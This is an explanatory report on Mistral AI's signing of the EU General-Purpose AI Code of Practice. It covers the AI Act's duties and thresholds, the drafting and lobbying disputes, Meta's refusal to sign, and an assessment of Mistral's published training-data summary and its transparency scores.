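# Mistral AI and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

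## What the Code is and what signing it means

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, released it on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). A company that signs agrees to follow the Code's measures and can then point to them when officials check whether it complies with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689).

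Mistral AI has signed the whole Code. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, former researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, founded the company in Paris in 2023. Some of its models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Others are proprietary, and customers can only use them through a hosted service. The difference matters legally because the AI Act is more lenient towards some freely licensed models than towards closed ones.

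### The law behind the Code

The Code rests on Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, so a company first has to work out whether it has such a model. The Act defines one broadly, as a model that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because nobody can measure that directly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a numerical test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations a computer performs) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

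For an ordinary large language model, the training computation is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 1.54 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission deliberately set the threshold low, at the amount typical for a model with about a billion parameters. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not a GPAI model.

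The second threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first. A model above it is legally presumed to pose systemic risk. This means a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. By the 6 × P × D formula, a model trained on the same 18 trillion tokens would cross this threshold at about 93 billion parameters.

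The formula is only a start, because more than a single training run counts toward this threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the company discarded. It excludes evaluations, exploratory research and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a company distils a smaller one. Providers may choose their own estimation method, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. An outsider who knows only a model's size and roughly how much data it was trained on can easily misjudge whether it meets the threshold.

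A provider whose model meets the threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the provider can use that notification to argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced systems. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

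Every GPAI provider has four duties under Article 53; the European Commission's *Article 53* has the wording in force since July 2026. A provider must keep technical documentation, including an account of training and testing, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models. It must give information to "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law that respects the text and data mining opt-out, which lets rightsholders reserve their works against automated copying. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office.

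Article 55 (full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

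None of this specifies how thorough an evaluation has to be, or which signals from a website count as an opt-out. To fill that gap, Article 56 gives the AI Office the job of encouraging codes of practice, which should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Model providers, national authorities, academics and civil society groups can help to draft them.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from documenting them for the AI Office and for downstream companies. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission explained in its guidelines that these duties remain because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

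"Open-source" is also narrower here than "open-weight". The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, along with information on the architecture and how to use the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

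The other condition is that the model itself must be free of charge. A provider loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses, or if the model is available only through the provider's own paid platform. It keeps the exemption if it sells support, premium versions or extra tools alongside a model that people can still download and use for free. Because Mistral has a mixture of releases, the exemption can apply to some of its models and not others, and a model does not qualify just because its weights can be downloaded.

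### The three chapters

The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all GPAI providers. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the Copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers commit to adopting a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they assess and limit those risks, and to reporting to the AI Office on each model before release.

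These commitments do not cover the public summary of training content. The Transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial web edition). Article 53(1)(d) itself requires the summary, which must follow the official template, so Mistral would have to publish one for its GPAI models even if it had not signed the Code.

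A company does not have to sign every chapter. Under Article 56(7) (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 56*), a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may limit itself to the Article 53 duties unless it expressly asks to join the full Code. It can still choose to sign the Safety and Security chapter. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing, a provider that does this without developing or intending to develop a model with systemic risk should specify which of its models it will bring under the chapter. A full signature therefore does not prove that the signatory has a model above 10^25 FLOP.

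### What a signature changes

The practical benefit of signing is that a company can use the Code to prove its compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to do so, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Officials will focus on whether a signatory follows the Code. A company that does not sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

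That comparison makes the Code something of a yardstick even for companies that reject it. They have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as signatories. They may meet those duties by other means, but the Commission's example of a good explanation starts from the Code. A provider that signs only some chapters is in the same position for the others.

Under Article 53(4), companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. Only these standards, which are technical norms that standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company which follows them complies with the law. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrongly attributed this presumption to the Code, while the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2025) stated the point correctly within days of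 the Code's publication. According to the Code's own objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

A signatory that carries out every measure in the Copyright chapter has shown that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but not that its copying was lawful. The chapter leaves that question to national courts and ultimately to the Court of Justice of the EU, and a rightsholder can still sue.

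A company signs the Code by having a senior executive sign a form and send it to the AI Office. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign the new version if the text changes.

Article 56(6) of the AI Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, replaced that paragraph, and the new wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, no longer contains this power.

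Signatories can also join a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reported that it first met at the end of January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the Safety and Security and Copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

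### Dates and fines

The duties for GPAI providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change that deadline.

The European Commission does not require providers to retrain these older models, or make them unlearn material, where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such cases in their copyright policy and public summary.

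During the first year, the AI Office offered to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment at once. This offer had limited value because the Commission could not fine anyone that year, whether or not they had signed. The benefit for signatories was closer cooperation with the office that would later judge them.

Even now, the AI Office intends to begin with dialogue rather than fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), written shortly before the August date, the European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice. If these fail, it can demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, and require measures to reduce risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market.

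The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for GPAI providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. Other penalty rules in the Act give small firms the lower of two amounts, but Article 101 does not. The 7% figure often mentioned in accounts of the Act applies to practices that Article 5 prohibits outright, for which Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* gives a ceiling of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

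Before it fines a provider, the Commission must give it a hearing and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds for a fine include breaching the Act, giving misleading answers to a request for information, and refusing to open a model for evaluation, but not breaking a commitment in the Code. The distinction may matter little in practice, because a signatory that abandons the Code's measures also loses its evidence of compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also expected the AI Office to hold signatories to the Code's standard from August 2026. When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take Code commitments into account, and under the guidelines, those the provider has implemented may lower the amount.

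## Drafting, signature and Meta's refusal

### The drafting

The thirteen experts began work in September 2024 as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. Companies, academics, rightsholders and campaigners could comment during the meetings or, under the European Commission's procedure, in writing within two weeks. The Commission usually gives the number of participants as more than 1,000, while *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, puts it at nearly 1,400 for the first round. The experts released drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025.

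Companies that develop GPAI models had additional access to the drafting process through several workshops held only for them. The AI Office held the first on 23 October 2024 because these companies are the Code's main addressees, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, names Mistral as one of the European companies involved. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the invitation list.

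What Mistral said in those workshops is unknown. Sources told the two groups that other participants never received the minutes, despite a promise to share them. No written submission by Mistral on any draft appears to be public. The lobby papers the two groups obtained came from Meta, Google and Microsoft.

The two groups complained that everyone else had far less access. Civil society organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where other participants could upvote them, and could react during meetings only with emojis. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the complaint, saying that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech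 watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for providers, which shows that it treated them differently, although it had a reason to.

It is harder to show that this access changed the text. Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence concerns large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft listed this among the systemic risks that providers had to assess, Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for it to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. The third draft also replaced "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. The experts may have had other reasons for these changes, and nothing links either change to Mistral. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that a small set of leading US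 firms had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end. Mistral had the privileges of a model provider, but no public evidence shows that it belonged to this smaller group.

Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two groups took a related complaint, about conflicts of interest in the drafting, to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Their April report had found that consultants helping the AI Office run the process had business ties to model providers. It described ties with US companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

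Some of the sharpest criticism came from France, where Mistral is based. In its *Avis politique relatif au code de bonnes pratiques en matière d’intelligence artificielle* (2025), dated 14 May, the Senate's committee on European affairs called the third draft unambitious and objected to the "reasonable efforts" wording. It urged the Commission to stand firm against AI providers that were using their signatures as blackmail. It added that European technological sovereignty must not become a cover for plundering data. The committee named no company, but this last remark fits a French developer better than an American one.

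By then the experts had missed the legal deadline of 2 May, and the US government had written to the Commission to push back against the Code. The final text, published on 10 July, contained 40 measures. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code (*European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

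### The request for a two-year delay

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code was published, a group of European business leaders wrote to the Commission asking it to pause the AI Act. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, signed for the company. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The letter had 46 signatories at first, and the initiative's website now lists 58, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz.

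The signatories wanted a two-year pause before "key obligations" took effect, including the duties for high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026, and those for GPAI models, due in August 2025. The Code deals with the GPAI duties, so Mensch was asking to postpone duties that his company would soon promise to meet by following it. The signatories complained that these duties were a month away and the Code had still not appeared. The letter did not criticise any measure in the Code.

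That complaint was already going out of date. Caroli and Uuk (2025) pointed out in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that the drafters presented an overview of the final text to participants, including model providers, on the same day. Both wanted the rules to go ahead, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken part in the drafting. They also noted that Mensch had said publicly about three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. Someone can think that regulation is not the main obstacle and still want more time to comply, but the two positions together make it hard to tell how strongly Mistral objected to the Act.

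The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," Regnier told reporters at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said the deadlines were in the law and the Commission's job was to enforce it. But because the Code was voluntary, he said, the Commission could discuss when signatories would have to start applying it, possibly at the end of 2025. He also mentioned a simplification package planned for later in the year, which became the Digital Omnibus.

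### Mistral commits, then signs

Mistral probably announced that it would sign the Code within about a day of its publication, though the exact time is uncertain. On 10 July, *European Union Unveils Rules for Powerful A.I. Systems* (Satariano, 2025) reported in The New York Times that it was unclear which companies would join and that Mistral had not responded to a request for comment. By the following evening, OpenAI had announced that it would sign, and MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) described it as the second leading AI company to do so, after Mistral.

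At that stage Mistral had only promised to sign. The AI Office invited companies to sign on 17 July and said it would publish their names on 1 August, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* said that Mistral had "already signed", while MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), from 18 July, said only that it would. The first official confirmation that Mistral had signed is the list of 1 August, which named 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

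Mistral does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. OpenAI explained its own by calling the Code a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

Mistral's decision to sign was compatible with its recent request for a delay. Once the Commission had refused to move the deadline, Mistral's duties were going to start on 2 August whether it signed or not, and it could choose only how to show that it was meeting them. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, also signed both the letter and the Code.

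### Meta refuses

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes his two objections, that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he also said Meta shared the concerns of the European businesses that had asked for more time. One of those businesses was Mistral, which had committed to the Code a week before Meta's refusal.

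Press reports of the statement give no examples of the alleged uncertainties or excessive measures, so the objections can only be tested in general terms.

Kaplan had a point about legal uncertainty. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* concluded that the Code "does not provide legal certainty", partly because following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission claimed only that signatories would have more certainty than companies that took another route. That is probably right, and refusing to sign does little to reduce the uncertainty Kaplan complained about, since Meta still has the same duties and must justify its own methods.

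On the second objection, Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* noted the drafters' statement that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. The Code could still go further than its drafters say, and it is more specific than the Act. For example, the Act requires a policy for identifying and respecting copyright opt-outs, while the Code commits signatories to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file websites use to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. A company can reject that method and still comply with the law.

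In practice, though, the Code also puts pressure on companies that reject it. Replying to Meta, a Commission spokesperson called it voluntary but "a solid benchmark", and said that companies that complied by other means might face more scrutiny. If officials measure everyone against the Code, its details matter to Meta too. Kaplan's second objection is weak as a legal claim, but it has some force as a description of how the Commission intends to supervise companies.

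The timing suggests that the code's final wording did not decide Meta's refusal. In early 2025, Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper, and its top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. The third draft met several of the industry's demands, but Meta's verdict stayed much the same. The Commission had made clear before 18 July that companies could opt out of individual chapters, so Meta could have rejected the parts it disliked and signed the rest.

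### Four ways to respond

By the morning of 22 July, Anthropic had said that it would sign the Code, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Google followed on 30 July, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

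Google's reservations have no apparent legal effect. The Commission lists Google as a full signatory, like Mistral, and both have made the same commitments. Google gained a public record of its objections, which it can use when the Code comes up for review. Mistral signed without any known reservations, although its chief executive had asked in early July to postpone all the GPAI duties.

Elon Musk's company xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. According to Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, the company said that the rest of the Code contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions over-reach. The safety chapter has the most demanding commitments, but xAI accepted it and rejected the two chapters that apply to every GPAI provider. A source at a non-profit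 who followed the drafting described a similar pattern across the industry, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluations, but "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

Signing the whole Code, signing part of it and refusing to sign differ mainly in how much a company has to prove by its own methods. Mistral and Google can rely on the Code to show that they meet every duty except the training-data summary. xAI can rely on it only for the safety duties, and Meta cannot rely on it for any.

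### Why Mistral signed and Meta did not

Mistral and Meta were both releasing open-weight models in 2025, so openness alone cannot explain why Mistral signed the code and Meta refused. Meta gave reasons for its refusal, though they may not be its only ones. Explanations of Mistral's decision are all inferred from its circumstances.

The most persuasive explanation for Mistral's signature is its home market. Mistral presents itself as the European alternative to American AI, which would have been harder to sell to European customers if it had rejected the EU's own code. It relied on the same position in a later policy paper, arguing that EU institutions should use European AI by default, provided that the products meet strict "functionality, security, and compliance criteria". A company that wants public bodies to prefer it on those terms has good reason to look compliant. Meta had less to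 lose from a dispute with Brussels and had the US government openly on its side, but the same was true of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all signed.

A more specific version of the same explanation is that Mistral signed because of its public-sector customers. Luxembourg signed a strategic partnership with Mistral on 17 June 2025, about three weeks before the Code was published, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). Later that year, after Mistral had signed the Code, the French economy ministry and the state's digital directorate agreed to a trial of Mistral Medium across ministries, under the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Governments were clearly important to Mistral's business, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked it to sign the Code.

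Cost could also have played a part. Designing and justifying alternatives to the Code's measures costs roughly the same regardless of a company's size, so it would burden Mistral more than Meta, which can easily afford the lawyers. But the Code's measures cost money too, and a small company might have preferred something simpler. Neither company has published figures that would settle this.

The Safety and Security chapter may also have affected Meta and Mistral differently. Outside estimates indicate that Meta had already trained models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it was less clear whether Mistral had done so by mid-2025. If Mistral expected the chapter not to apply to its models for some time, signing it would have imposed little immediate burden. This explains Mistral's choice better than Meta's. Meta could have signed the rest of the Code without that chapter, and the legal duties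 for systemic-risk models would have applied to it either way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also develop some of the most advanced models, and they accepted the chapter.

Companies' commercial positions seem to explain their decisions on signing better than the content of the Code does. Mistral had an unusually strong interest in being seen to comply, and signing early was an easy way to achieve that. Meta's refusal is harder to explain, since companies with similar legal exposure and complaints signed.

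### What Mistral asked for next

Mistral continued to campaign for lighter rules after signing the code. *European AI*, its 2026 policy paper, calls for simpler EU digital regulation "without sacrificing underlying regulatory goals". It extends the argument of the 2025 letter to all new rules, proposing that none should apply until the standards, guidelines and implementing acts that explain them are available. This would have prevented the GPAI duties from starting in August 2025, because the harmonised standards for them did not exist.

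Other requests concern GPAI models directly. Mistral wants clearer documentation requirements, faster work on standards and defined thresholds for systemic risk. The last request implies that Mistral finds the Act's existing numerical threshold inadequate, but the proposal does not include a different figure. The company also wants GPAI developers to be able to use EU-level regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products in real conditions under official supervision.

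Many of Mistral's other proposals concern paperwork. It suggests common templates for the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the Data Act, a single platform for reporting incidents, and an online portal where developers could generate standardised compliance reports. A company that had met a duty under one law would not have to repeat an equivalent duty under another. These changes would make compliance cheaper but leave most of the underlying duties in place, which is consistent with Mistral's decision to sign the code after asking for a delay.

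The Digital Omnibus gave the letter's signatories part of what they wanted. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is sixteen months after the original deadline of August 2026, short of the two years the signatories had requested. The postponement helps companies that build or use high-risk systems, including many of the industrial firms that signed alongside Mensch. It did not cover the GPAI duties, which had already applied to Mistral for almost a year.

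## Transparency and copyright: what Mistral promised and published

The Transparency and Copyright chapters require Mistral to disclose little to the public. Its main public disclosure is the summary of training content, which the AI Act itself requires.

### Documentation for officials and customers

Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory completes a standard form for each model by the time it releases the model in the EU. The form covers the model's architecture, size, licence and intended uses, how the company trained it, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy the training took. The signatory has to keep the form up to date and store old versions for ten years after the model's release.

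Companies that build on the model receive the entries they need from the form and can ask for more, normally with an answer within 14 days. The AI Office sees the entries meant for it only when it makes a formal request, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Signatories do not have to publish any of the information, though the drafters encourage them to consider publishing some of it. A company could therefore comply fully with this chapter and still look secretive, and outsiders cannot check whether Mistral has completed the required documentation.

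For some of Mistral's models, the open-source exemption removes even these duties. Three of its releases show how much depends on the licence:

- Ministral 3 8B has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The exemption covers it, provided it poses no systemic risk.
- Mistral Medium 3 is proprietary, so all the Article 53 duties apply. Because Mistral released it in May 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.
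- Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, has a "modified MIT" licence. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence gives no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million.

Devstral 2 probably does not qualify for the exemption, because its revenue limit restricts use in much the same way as the user limits that the Commission's guidelines rule out. If so, Mistral would have to document the model in full, even though its weights are public. Mistral still needs a copyright policy and a public summary for all three models.

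### The copyright commitments

The Copyright chapter first requires a signatory to write a copyright policy, keep it up to date, and make someone within the company responsible for it. Publishing a summary of the policy is optional.

Most of the detail concerns crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. A signatory's crawlers may not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers. They must avoid websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. They must also obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs. The signatory commits to publishing information for rightsholders about its crawlers and how they handle opt-outs.

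The chapter also covers model output, with signatories committing to technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training material and to banning infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation can replace the ban. Signatories must also give rightsholders a contact and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded.

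These rules barely cover material that someone else has already collected. The final text dropped even the third draft's "reasonable efforts" commitment on third-party datasets. Major copyright holders had already complained that the draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" when crawlers come across their work (Fortune, 2025).

### One summary, answer by answer

Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 8B best shows what the company is willing to disclose. If Mistral trained the model, which has about 8 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens, the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the indicative threshold for a GPAI model.

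The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to cover every stage of training and all types of data, whether or not copyright protects them. Providers do not have to list individual works, and they can describe private datasets in general terms to protect trade secrets. The Commission wants more detail on public datasets and crawled websites. The table compares its main requests with the answers in Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

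| Subject | What the Commission asks for | Mistral's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three broad ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | A name and link for each | Common Crawl, without a link |
| Commercial licences from rightsholders | Yes or no | "Other", with a reference to "data access agreements" |
| Crawler names | Names or identifiers | "NA" |
| Crawling period | First and last month | "Up to July 2025" |
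| Websites crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Types of website only |
| User data | The services it came from | No service named |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3 and unnamed internal models |
| Signatory of the Code | Yes or no | Yes |

The answer on size is adequate because an exact figure is optional. Other developers have given one, including the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), which reported 17 trillion tokens for its open model Apertus on the same form.

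Mistral named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation publishes in dated snapshots. Without knowing which snapshots Mistral used, a publisher cannot check whether they contain its pages. Mistral also wrote that its datasets "include" Common Crawl, so it may have used other large ones. The Commission counts a dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.

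Mistral's "NA" for crawler names is the hardest answer to defend, because it ticked "yes" when asked whether it had used crawlers. The European Commission lists crawler names among the things rightsholders will learn from a summary. Websites need these names to block particular crawlers through robots.txt. Without them, a site can still block all crawlers, but that also shuts out search engines.

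Mistral refers readers to its documentation website for more on opt-outs. When Stanford researchers checked the site in 2025, they found a program named MistralAI-User, which fetches pages when someone asks Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, a question. According to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, Mistral stated that this program does not collect training data. Blocking it would therefore not have kept a website out of the training set.

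Mistral also gave no domain names. It described the most relevant domains as general-knowledge websites, academic and technical repositories, and government or legal sites such as patent portals. Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer domains (the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower), but they still have to name them. Mistral's description would not help a newspaper or a novelist find out whether the company had collected their work.

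Mistral's answer on earlier models has another gap. The company lists Mistral Small 3.1, from March 2025, as a model that Ministral 3 8B depends on. The Commission allows a modified model's summary to cover only the data used for the modification, with a link to the original model's summary. Mistral gave no link, and the summary for a model that old is not due until August 2027. Mistral did not make clear whether its answers include the older model's data.

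Some of the missing information was available elsewhere. In its technical documentation for Mistral Large 3, a bigger model released on the same day, Mistral named Le Chat and its developer platform as sources of user data. In the summary for Ministral 3 8B, it mentioned only "user interaction data", subject to an opt-out, and referred readers to its privacy policy.

### When the summary appeared

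The document is dated 31 July 2025 but gives 2 December 2025 as the day the model went on the market. Mistral probably typed the wrong year. *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gives 31 July 2026 as the last update of a nearly identical summary.

Other evidence also points to 2026. A week after the release, Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the advocacy group Open Future complained that they had seen no meaningful summaries for new models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces the single paragraph Mistral had published for Mistral Large 3, in the technical documentation. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries after an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026, none of them from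 a major provider. They still reported none from leading developers in a March article for Tech Policy Press.

The Commission expects a summary by the day a model goes on the EU market. If the July 2026 date is right, Mistral published about eight months late, two days before the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules, despite having been a signatory to the code the whole time. Mistral has not given a reason for the timing, but the threat of enforcement seems to explain it better than the company's commitment to the code does.

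Warso and Keller suggested that providers were waiting for someone else to go first. They also suspected that providers were reluctant to admit that all the major developers train on much the same public data, which lists of domain names would make obvious.

### How Mistral compares

The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries on two scales. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. Blankvoort and colleagues developed 242 checks for the grading, covering the document as a whole and each part of the template. The grades are the researchers' judgement of quality, and a poor grade does not establish that a company broke the law.

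The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives all five of the Mistral summaries it evaluated a C for both transparency and usefulness. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, gets a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness on each of its three summaries. OpenAI and Google, both signatories, do slightly better than Mistral on transparency, but OpenAI does worse on usefulness. A model from Microsoft, which also signed, gets the lowest grades, a D and an F.

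Small open developers do far better. The French company Pleias received an A+ on both scales for one of its summaries, and the summary for the first version of Apertus received an A and an A+. Developers can clearly write a good summary with the template, though those that train only on openly licensed or public datasets have less to hide and face less legal risk.

Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 3B, which is largely identical to the one for the 8B model, scored 100% for transparency on data processing, including opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but only 40% on crawled data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. It criticised Mistral for leaving out crawler names and for putting its summaries on a page that was hard to find, but credited the company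 for publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, where Google had used one document for several.

The lab lists Devstral 2 and Devstral Small among 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. The case for Devstral 2 looks strong, since it came out in December 2025 and an open licence would not exempt Mistral. The case for Devstral Small is less certain because the lab does not say which version it means, and the original, from May 2025, would not need a summary until August 2027.

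*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about one flagship model. The average score was about 41. Mistral got 18 for Mistral Medium 3, the lowest score of any company that had signed the whole Code. It got no points on the 34 indicators about how companies build their models, which include training data and computing power. On the data indicators, the researchers cited Mistral's statement: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

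Mistral had scored 55 the year before, but the drop exaggerates the change. The researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and left only nine unchanged. Mistral also submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to rely on public information. Even so, a company that publishes almost nothing about its data will score badly under any version of the index. The public summaries have gaps, but they are an improvement on publishing so little.

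Signatories scored 11.2 points higher than non-signatories on average, but this does not show that signing made them more open. The researchers had gathered most of the information before the Code came out, and they believe it had not affected the scores. The sample is also small, and without IBM, which scored 95, the gap falls to about 4 points. Five of the eight signatories had written their own reports, compared with two of the five non-signatories, and such reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the index, also helped write the Code.

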